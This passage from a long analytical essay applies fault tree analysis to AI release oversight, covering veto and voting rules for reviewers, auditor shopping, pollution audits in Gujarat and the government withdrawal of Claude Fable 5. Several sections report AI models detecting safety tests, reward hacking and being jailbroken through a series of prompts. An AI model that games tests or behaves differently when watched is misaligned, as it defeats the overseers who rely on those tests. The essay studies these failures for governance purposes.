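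A stop also applies only to the release the developer had planned. By early December, the startup Gray Swan had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the successor had the lowest rate of reward hacking of the models compared, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. The result is encouraging, but reward hacking is not the fault Jain described, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1. In the tree, GPT-6.2 is a new release that every overseer has to judge again. If the old faults were still there and nobody noticed, the earlier stop would only have delayed their release.

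### Doubts about GPT-4o

In an older case, from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote publicly the following month that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but its other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. The company had no specific test for excessive agreement before deployment. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

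Under the definition of an objection used here, a tester who says that a model feels off has not recommended against releasing it, so this case would count as silence ("does not voice the finding") rather than as advice that the developer disregarded. The two readings lead to different remedies. If the testers had clearly opposed the launch, OpenAI could give their opposition more weight. If they had only expressed unease, OpenAI could start by asking each of them a yes-or-no question about whether to release the model as planned.

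The update probably wasn't dangerous by the tree's standard, so the case is weak evidence of how often companies release dangerous models over objections. But it suggests that a single value of *h* may be too optimistic. The testers were most useful because the measurements had missed the problem, but the favorable results also made their impressions easy to set aside. A company will probably listen to an adviser whose objection agrees with a failed test. When the tests have missed the danger, the adviser has only their own judgment to set against good results, so *h* is likely to be higher.

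### What companies do with published findings

Publication is the power outsiders most often have. The largest study of its effects is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

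The researchers then classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

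They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%). They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one led to binding action.

The study's 86% is not an estimate of *n*, although it is close to the 90% assumed above. In the tree, *n* is the probability that nobody stops the release of a dangerous model after a listed overseer has publicly objected to it. An evaluation report may describe a weakness without taking any position on release. Academics also tend to get a model when everyone else does, so many of the findings probably concerned models that were already public, and no response to them could have stopped the release.

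The study's strict definition of a response could make companies look less responsive than they are. A developer might read a report and fix the problem without ever mentioning the report. The study would count that as no response, although users would be just as safe as if the developer had credited the evaluators. Warnings that a developer resolved privately before launch may never have appeared in a published report, so the sample could also miss some of the evaluators' successes.

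Other differences have the opposite effect. A safeguard that the company added a month after launch would count as a response in the study but would come too late to count in the tree. A safeguard that made a dangerous model somewhat less dangerous, but still not safe to release, could also count in the study but not in the tree.

The study also counts findings, whereas the tree counts releases. If evaluators publish five findings about one model and the developer cancels the launch in response to one of them, 80% of the findings have no response, but the model has not been released.

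The Belfer Center figure still matters because it shows how seldom the public record lets anyone trace a safety measure back to an outside finding. The four researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A duty to reply publicly to each significant finding would also produce some of the data needed to estimate *n*. The analyst would still need a list of public objections to particular releases, made before launch, with the outcome of each, and that list may be very short.

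Until someone compiles the data, it makes sense to try a range of values for *n*. With the other assumed values unchanged, B is 0.072 if *n* is 0.5 and 0.12 if *n* is 1. Publication therefore helps in this example even if it works only occasionally, but it can't make up for a veto holder that misses one dangerous model in five.

### Writing the deadline into the tree

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of events. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga define a standard tree as a function that takes the set of basic events that have occurred and gives 1 for each gate that fails and 0 for each gate that does not. Because a set has no order, the function gives the same result whether an evaluator objects before or after the developer launches.

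The simplest remedy is to put the deadline in the wording of each event. For example, "The evaluator does not object" becomes "the evaluator has not objected by the release date". The event is then still true if an objection arrives a day late, and the gates don't have to model timing. Events further along a branch need deadlines too. Otherwise a chief executive who accepted an adviser's recommendation a week after launch would count as having followed it.

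This wording also captures the effect of an earlier launch. Suppose each overseer would object to 80% of dangerous models by the planned date, and these objections are equally likely to arrive on any of the last 20 days. If the company launches five days early, a quarter of the objections come too late. Each overseer's probability of silence rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, even though no evaluator has become worse at finding danger. A rises eightfold, from 0.008 to 0.064. B more than doubles, from 0.110 to 0.263, if the developer and the public respond to the remaining objections as before.

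Overseers can waste the time they have. Vesely and colleagues describe a well-funded Professor Jones, who starts with one part of a problem, follows one fascinating question to another, and gradually drifts away from the information that a decision requires. When the decision is due, that information is missing, even though the same effort could have produced it. An evaluator with two weeks before a launch faces the same risk. A strange behavior may deserve a month of study, but the evaluator first has to run the tests that could justify an objection.

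Some faults depend on the order of two events that both happen before the release. Suppose a safety board votes to approve a model and the developer also does a final round of training. The board can judge the finished model only if the training comes first; otherwise it approves a version that users will never see. Fault tree analysts model such cases with a PRIORITY AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur in a stated order. Assume that the board always votes in the month before launch, that the developer retrains the model in that month 30% of the time, and that retraining is equally likely to come before or after the vote. An ordinary AND gate would give the fault a probability of 30%, while a PRIORITY AND gate that requires the vote to come first would give it 15%.

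The analyst can often avoid the special gate by writing a more precise event, such as "the developer retrains the model after the vote". Engineers use dynamic fault trees for systems in which order matters throughout, but a tree with a single deadline probably doesn't need to be dynamic. Ruijters and Stoelinga call dynamic fault trees the best-known of several extensions developed to represent things that standard trees could not, such as spare parts management and changes in operating mode.

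### Claude Fable 5 and the power to withdraw a model

Some powers, such as the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, mostly apply after release. In June 2026, the US government used a different power to take Anthropic's most capable public model away from users three days after launch.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 with extra guardrails to make it suitable for the public. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic set it up to pass certain queries, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a different model. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government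 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Then researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, used a series of prompts to get information from Fable 5 that would be useful in a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about this. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

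At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It did not ban Fable 5 outright, but Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide to comply.

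The department's authority was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license to export something. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but the department applied it to all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

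The main legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had stated that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain, and by 23 June a company had sued to challenge the order.

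The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or remove the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not compare the evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order may belong in the fault tree for overseers wrongly blocking safe models.

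If the government was right that Fable 5 was dangerous, top event B had already occurred on 9 June, and the order on 12 June could not undo it. Amazon's warning also came too late to count as an objection to the launch, although it quickly reached people with the power to act. The same test a week earlier might have stopped the release.

The power to withdraw a model still has value, which an analyst could capture with a third top event, such as "a dangerous model is released and stays available for more than a week". Suppose that authorities and developers together fail to withdraw 40% of the dangerous models that get past every overseer. Using the earlier value for B, the probability of this event would be 0.110 × 0.4 = 0.044. The 40% would have to be the failure rate for those models specifically. Withdrawal can't recover what users obtained in the meantime, and it hardly works for a developer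 that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

Vesely and colleagues treat a four-engine aircraft that has lost one engine as a new system because it lands differently. The situation after the order was similarly new, because Anthropic could not restore access for foreign nationals without the Commerce Department's permission. This gave the department something close to a veto over the model's second release, though a court could have overruled it.

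The department allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In a letter seen by Bloomberg, he added that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models.

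The order may also have affected a launch at another company. While it was in force, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners approved by the administration before offering it more widely. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. The request was not a formal veto, so the tree would count it as advice, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that declined such a request. Developers may disregard less of an overseer's advice before launch if the overseer can withdraw a model afterward, which would lower *h* and therefore the probability of B.

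## Must every overseer agree to a release, or is one approval enough?

Suppose three reviewers vote on a release, and one of them wrongly approves a dangerous model. If the developer needs all three approvals, either of the other two can still stop the release, but if it needs only one, that mistake is enough to release the model.

Several reviewers provide redundancy only if any one of them can block a release. In that case, the tree for top event B (release not stopped) joins their mistakes with an AND gate, because every reviewer must wrongly approve a dangerous release for it to go ahead. If one approval is enough, the tree uses an OR gate instead, and each extra reviewer makes a dangerous release more likely.

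### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares these two rules for organizations that accept or reject projects. In their model of a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, which makes the final choice, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, and one firm can still accept a project that the other has rejected.

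Let *p* be the probability that a reviewer accepts a given project. If the two reviewers judge independently, the hierarchy accepts the project with probability *p*², and the polyarchy with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and the choice between the two systems depends on whether a project should go ahead when only one reviewer accepts it.

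If each reviewer misses a dangerous AI model 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time, two reviewers would disagree about 32% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, the reviewers would disagree about 1.6 dangerous models and 17.1 safe ones. Releasing all the models they disagree about would make sense only if a dangerous release did less than about 11 times as much harm as a safe release did good. For a model with a material risk of killing more than 50 people, the ratio could easily be higher.

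"Wrong release" and "wrong rejection" are clearer names for the two mistakes than "Type I error" and "Type II error", which are used inconsistently. Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a Type I error, while *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* uses that name for approving a bad one, such as launching a doomed rocket.

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration into a theory of organizational reliability that covers both kinds of error, and uses it to study NASA before and after the Challenger accident. For a space agency, a wrong release is a launch that ends in disaster, and a wrong rejection is a decision to ground a rocket that would have flown safely. If every office has to approve a launch, adding an office makes a wrong release less likely and a wrong rejection more likely.

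### Two approvals out of three

A developer might also need approval from a majority of its reviewers. Fault trees represent this with a voting gate, whose output occurs if at least *k* of its *N* inputs occur. As Ruijters and Stoelinga point out, an AND gate is the case in which all *N* must occur, and an OR gate is the case in which one is enough. They give the example of a computer that can lose one of its three memory units but not two. For a release that needs two approvals, the gate looks like this:

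```
The reviewers let a dangerous model through
  VOTING gate: at least 2 of 3
    Reviewer 1 approves the model
    Reviewer 2 approves the model
    Reviewer 3 approves the model
```

With the same assumed error rates, and independent reviewers, exactly two of the three approve a dangerous model with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. All three approve it with probability 0.008, so the chance of a wrong release is 0.104. The other rules give these results:

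| Approvals needed | Gate for a wrong release | Wrong release, given a dangerous model | Wrong rejection, given a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | AND | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Any two | Voting, 2 of 3 | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Any one | OR | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Only one reviewer exists | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If one approval is enough, three reviewers let through more than twice as many dangerous models as a single reviewer would. If two of the three must approve, they let through fewer dangerous models than a single reviewer would and block fewer safe ones.

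Wrong rejections need their own gates in the fault tree. If all three reviewers must approve a release, one wrong rejection blocks a safe model, so an OR gate joins the rejections. If one approval is enough, a safe model is blocked only when all three reviewers reject it, so an AND gate joins the rejections.

Adding reviewers can reduce both errors further. With five reviewers and a rule that four must approve, the chance of a wrong release is 0.007 and the chance of a wrong rejection is 0.081, both lower than with three reviewers who each have a veto. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement could make perfect decisions, provided their judgments were better than random. Cost prevents this, so Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost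 and examine how much agreement a committee should require.

For AI, independence may be scarcer than money, and no voting rule would help if all five reviewers relied on the same wrong report.

### How the rule changes the reviewers

The table keeps the reviewers' error rates fixed, but people may judge differently when they know the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. It therefore sets a stricter standard than a bureau in a hierarchy, which can rely on another bureau's check. Once the reviewers adjust their standards, the polyarchy may no longer accept more good projects, or more bad ones, than the hierarchy.

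Three AI reviewers with a veto each might check less carefully for the same reason, but each reviewer's miss rate would have to rise from 20% to 47% before they released as many dangerous models as the two-of-three rule does at 20%.

The stricter standard in a polyarchy is harder to count on. Firms in the model lose money on the bad projects they accept, but an auditor who approves a dangerous AI system may lose nothing if the system causes harm, and could lose a client by rejecting it.

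It also matters whether a release goes ahead by default. Sah and Stiglitz show that, if coordination costs nothing, requiring one approval out of two is equivalent to letting a project proceed unless both reviewers veto it. This holds when every reviewer gives an answer. If a reviewer runs out of time, the launch is delayed under a rule that requires its approval but goes ahead under a rule that only lets it veto. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though the UK AI Security Institute could not verify its final safeguards. A rule requiring the institute's approval would have delayed the release.

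### Choosing an auditor or a country

A law could let approved private bodies certify AI models, as California's SB 813 originally proposed. If a developer needs only one certificate and can choose which auditor issues it, it can try another auditor when its model fails. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one passes it is 49% with three auditors and 89% with ten. Licensing more auditors would therefore make the public less safe unless the law also stopped developers from shopping around.

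The next auditor could at least treat a refusal as a warning. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, the first auditor would refuse 4 of those 5 and about 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. About 30% of the refused models would be dangerous, compared with 5% of all models. The second auditor would have good reason to apply a tougher standard, but only if it knew about the refusal. Sah and Stiglitz make the same point about firms that label the projects they reject. A public register could label refused models in the same way, although a developer could still go straight to the auditor with the most lenient reputation.

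One approval can also be enough if a developer launches first in the most permissive country. If people elsewhere can reach the model over the internet, or the developer publishes its weights, that government's permission allows a worldwide release. A refusal from China's internet regulator, for example, would not stop a launch elsewhere. Even if the developer admits only local users, one of them could use the model to attack a computer network abroad.

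An analyst therefore can't put five national regulators under an AND gate merely because each has a veto at home. The gate would be right only if the developer had to satisfy all five before launching anywhere. A regulator that decides later can at least learn from what happened in the first country.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

When companies choose their own auditors, each auditor may also become less truthful. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, an Indian state that requires plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

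The system's existing safeguards let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors and barred audit firms from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors were skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

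- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

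Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

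Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same auditor, those from the new system showed higher pollution, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest auditors joining the new system.

A fault tree needs the chance that an auditor misses a violation when there is one. Under the old system, about 44 of every 100 repeat readings were over the limit, and auditors failed to report about 29 of those, a miss rate of roughly 65%. Under the new system, they failed to report about 5 of every 39 violations, or 14%. These estimates are rough because they come from overall differences between the reports and the repeat readings, where an auditor's errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

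The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Plants had reason to take an accurate report seriously, because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

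An engineer can check a chimney's smoke by measuring it again with the same standard equipment, but a second team testing an AI model could repeat the first team's mistake, especially if the model detects that it is being tested both times. Random assignment could also have a biosecurity group test a model's hacking ability, so a fund might have to choose at random only among evaluators with the right expertise.

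Still, random assignment would help even if it didn't make auditors more honest. With three auditors who each miss 20% of dangerous models, a developer that can try all of them gets a dangerous model approved 49% of the time. If it must accept the verdict of one auditor chosen at random, that falls to 20%.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would also rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. If the fund also repeated a random share of the tests, the plan would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

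### The pressure to weaken vetoes

The most obvious objection to three vetoes is that they block 27% of safe models at the assumed error rates. Developers lose revenue and users lose useful products, so both have reason to want the vetoes weakened. Governments may agree with them. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* says that political superiors tell agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration not to inhibit important technological advances. Reviews also cost money even when they block nothing. NASA (2013) recounts that cross-checks and reviews made its vehicles more dependable but more expensive, and that engineers and managers eventually made cutbacks under pressure to save money.

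This pressure could build without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Exactly one of the three reviewers would object to about 231 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, so a lone objector would be wrong 98% of the time. An executive who noticed this might start overruling lone objectors. The official rule would still require three approvals, but two would be enough in practice, and the share of dangerous models that get released would rise from 0.8% to 10.4%.

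CAIB, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, found that NASA had developed an informal chain of command and made decisions outside its own rules. An analyst should therefore choose the gate based on how an organization actually makes decisions, which may differ from its written procedure.

Supporters of vetoes can reply that counting blocked models is only half of the comparison. Nobody can weigh the two errors before modeling both. For the same 1,000 models, the three rules give these totals:

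| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released, out of 50 | Safe models blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.4 | 257 |
| Any two | 5.2 | 27 |
| Any one | 24.4 | 1 |

Requiring two approvals instead of one prevents about 19 dangerous releases and blocks about 26 more safe models. Requiring a third approval prevents about 5 more dangerous releases but blocks another 231 safe models. Requiring all three approvals is therefore best only if a dangerous release is at least 48 times as bad as blocking a safe model. A single approval is best only if a dangerous release is less than about 1.3 times as bad. If dangerous models were one-tenth as common, the threshold for requiring all three would rise from 48 to about 500.

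People will disagree about the right ratio, and it may differ between releases. A developer can often improve a blocked model and submit it again, so a wrong rejection may only cause a delay. That delay could still be serious if, for example, the model would have helped hospitals fix security flaws before criminals found them. Publishing a model's weights is much harder to undo than running a small trial with vetted users, so it would make sense to require every reviewer's approval to publish weights but only a majority's to run a trial.

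## What does the structure show before any probability is assigned?

Even without error rates for the overseers, an analyst can list the events that would stop each one from raising an alarm and look for events that appear on more than one list.

Suppose there are three overseers: the developer's internal safety team, an outside evaluator and a regulator that reviews the evidence before release. Few regulators do this today, so most real systems have less protection than this one. Giving each overseer all six ways of staying silent would make the tree too large to work through by hand, so this version has only five basic events:

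- *c*: the tests available before release do not show how the model behaves in use
- *e*: the developer withholds decisive evidence from outsiders
- *a1*: the internal team's own miss
- *a2*: the evaluator's own miss
- *a3*: the regulator's own miss

An overseer's own miss is anything else that keeps it from objecting in time, such as misreading a clear result. Running a poor test when a better one exists counts as *a2*, the evaluator's own miss. Event *c* occurs only when no available test would have revealed the danger. Event *e* cannot keep the internal team from objecting, because that team works for the developer and sees the evidence.

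```
A dangerous model is released and no listed
overseer has objected                               (top event A)
  INHIBIT gate, condition: the model is dangerous
    No overseer has objected
      AND gate
        Internal team has not objected
          OR gate
            c    tests do not show behavior in use
            a1   the team's own miss
        Evaluator has not objected
          OR gate
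            c    tests do not show behavior in use
            e    developer withholds decisive evidence
            a2   the evaluator's own miss
        Regulator has not objected
          OR gate
            c    tests do not show behavior in use
            e    developer withholds decisive evidence
            a3   the regulator's own miss
```

### Reducing the tree

Although *c* appears three times, it is a single event, like the flat battery under both smoke alarms.

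To keep the repeats from counting as separate failures, the analyst rewrites the tree in Boolean algebra, where + means "or" and · means "and". Taking the danger as given, the tree becomes:

```
A = (c + a1) · (c + e + a2) · (c + e + a3)
```

Vesely and colleagues simplify such expressions with three rules. The analyst can multiply out brackets as in ordinary algebra. An event combined with itself is the same event, so c · c = c. The third rule, which they call the law of absorption, is that if one event is enough to cause a failure, including its combination with a second event changes nothing, so c + c · e = c.

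The two outsiders' brackets come first:

```
(c + e + a2) · (c + e + a3)
  = c·c + c·e + c·a3 + e·c + e·e + e·a3 + a2·c + a2·e + a2·a3
  = c + e + a2·a3
```

Both outsiders are silent if the tests fail, if the developer withholds the evidence, or if each makes its own mistake. The analyst then brings in the internal team:

```
(c + a1) · (c + e + a2·a3)
  = c·c + c·e + c·a2·a3 + a1·c + a1·e + a1·a2·a3
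  = c + a1·e + a1·a2·a3
```

Each remaining term is a minimal cut set:

| Minimal cut set | What has happened |
|---|---|
| {*c*} | The tests hide the danger from everyone |
| {*a1*, *e*} | The team misses the danger, and the outsiders never get the evidence that would have revealed it |
| {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*} | All three overseers make their own mistakes |

A single event can disable all three overseers. Vesely and colleagues advise designers to put AND gates as near the top of a tree as possible, so that no single event can cause the top event. The oversight tree follows this advice, but the AND gate doesn't protect against an event that appears under all of its inputs. The system would therefore violate any law requiring that no single failure defeat oversight.

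Even if the evaluator and the regulator made no mistakes, both would still say nothing if *c* occurred, or if *a1* and *e* occurred together. These are the first two cut sets, so training them to read results more carefully would help only with the third.

An analyst can reduce a tree of this size by hand. For larger trees, an analyst can use SAPHIRE, software that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed to find the cut sets and rank the basic events by importance (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011, *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*).

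### What has to go right

A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose non-occurrence is enough to prevent the top event. To find the path sets, the analyst replaces every event with its opposite and swaps the AND and OR gates, which gives what engineers call the dual tree. The cut sets of the dual tree are the path sets of the original:

- {*c*, *a1*}: the tests work and the team does its job
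- {*c*, *e*, *a2*}: the tests work, the developer shares the evidence and the evaluator does its job
- {*c*, *e*, *a3*}: the tests work, the developer shares the evidence and the regulator does its job

There is one path for each overseer, and every path needs the tests to work. Vesely and colleagues describe a simpler system with the same weakness, in which water reaches a reactor through one valve and then through either of two pumps. The flow stops if the valve closes or both pumps fail, and a third pump would not help if the valve closed.

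The internal team has the shortest path because it doesn't depend on the developer sharing evidence with outsiders. This gives it fewer ways to fail in this tree, but it might still fail more often than the others.

### Counting the states

Another way to compare the events is by their structural importance. For each event, the other four can each occur or not, which gives 16 possible states. The event is decisive in a state if the top event happens with it but not without it, and the number of such states measures its structural importance.

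Without *c*, the team would have objected in 8 of the 16 states. In the other 8, the team misses the danger, but an outsider would have objected in 3. So *c* is decisive in 11 states.

| Event | Decisive in | When it is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 11 of 16 | At least one overseer would otherwise have objected |
| *a1* | 5 of 16 | The tests work, but both outsiders are silent |
| *e* | 3 of 16 | The tests work, the team misses the danger, and at least one outsider would otherwise have objected |
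| *a2* | 1 of 16 | Only the evaluator could still have objected |
| *a3* | 1 of 16 | Only the regulator could still have objected |

The count treats every state as equally likely, which amounts to giving each event a 50% chance. It therefore measures an event's position in the tree, not how often the event occurs.

### Do tests show how a model behaves in use?

Because *c* has such an important position in the tree, it matters whether there is evidence for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

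The problem can occur even when a model doesn't recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Three overseers who relied on those benchmarks would all have missed the difference.

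The problem extends across companies and countries. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that could detect evaluations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper Anthropic published in November on another gap. Tests that use a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model could refuse a harmful request at first, then help after the user has gradually changed the context.

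*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, makes the most direct comparison of tests with real use, covering six models in a safety test and in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether models respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

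The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that just telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

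This study supports only part of *c*. It shows that a test can misrepresent how a model behaves in use, but the models studied looked worse than they were, which would tend to block safe models. For *c*, a dangerous model has to look safer than it is. That could happen if a safety test's purpose is obvious and the model behaves more safely as a result. The study doesn't show how often this happens, and its six models and approximate matching of test cases to real ones limit the conclusions.

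According to Infobae, OpenAI believes that tests could overestimate or underestimate misbehavior in real use, and that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. A new model may detect a test that an earlier one did not, so evidence that *c* was unlikely last year might not apply to a new release.

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the independence of the field. In the tree, poor science can cause *c* and silence everyone, while an evaluator's lack of independence belongs under *a2* and silences only that evaluator.

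### What outsiders do not see

There is also evidence that *e* is possible. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and that much of this stays private. A developer may have a good reason for withholding it, such as protecting security or intellectual property, but the reason makes no difference in the tree because an outsider who lacks the decisive evidence will stay silent.

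METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how an evaluator can have extensive access and still depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information. The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but each could redact its own private information and could leave the project unannounced at any point before approving that information for the report. A regulator therefore could not tell from the report whether a fifth company had joined and left.

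METR wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced some decisions, including which redactions to contest. It also wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The pilot is therefore evidence that *e* could happen, and some evidence that it didn't happen to METR in this case.

A redaction in the evaluator's public report could also cause only the regulator to miss the danger. Adding it to the regulator's branch as event *r* produces one more cut set, {*a1*, *a2*, *r*}. In that case the team and the evaluator both miss the danger, and the regulator never sees the material that might have revealed their mistake.

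Both shared events undermine the same requirement, that overseers can evaluate AI systems independently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI governance on six dimensions and argues that all of them depend on this ability. One of the six is institutional resilience, which includes redundancy and resistance to single points of failure. If that argument is right, redundancy can't make up for a general inability to evaluate the model, because redundancy depends on being able to evaluate it.

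### Adding a fourth overseer

Suppose a government can fund one more overseer. How that overseer changes the cut sets depends on which shared events could also silence it. Let *a4* be the new overseer's own miss.

| Fourth overseer | Its branch | Minimal cut sets of the new tree |
|---|---|---|
| Another outside evaluator | *c* + *e* + *a4* | {*c*}, {*a1*, *e*}, {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*, *a4*} |
| An evaluator with an insider's access | *c* + *a4* | {*c*}, {*a1*, *e*, *a4*}, {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*, *a4*} |
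| Someone who watches real use through the developer's records | *e* + *a4* | {*c*, *e*}, {*c*, *a4*}, {*a1*, *e*}, {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*, *a4*} |
| Someone who depends on neither tests nor the developer's evidence | *a4* | {*c*, *a4*}, {*a1*, *e*, *a4*}, {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*, *a4*} |

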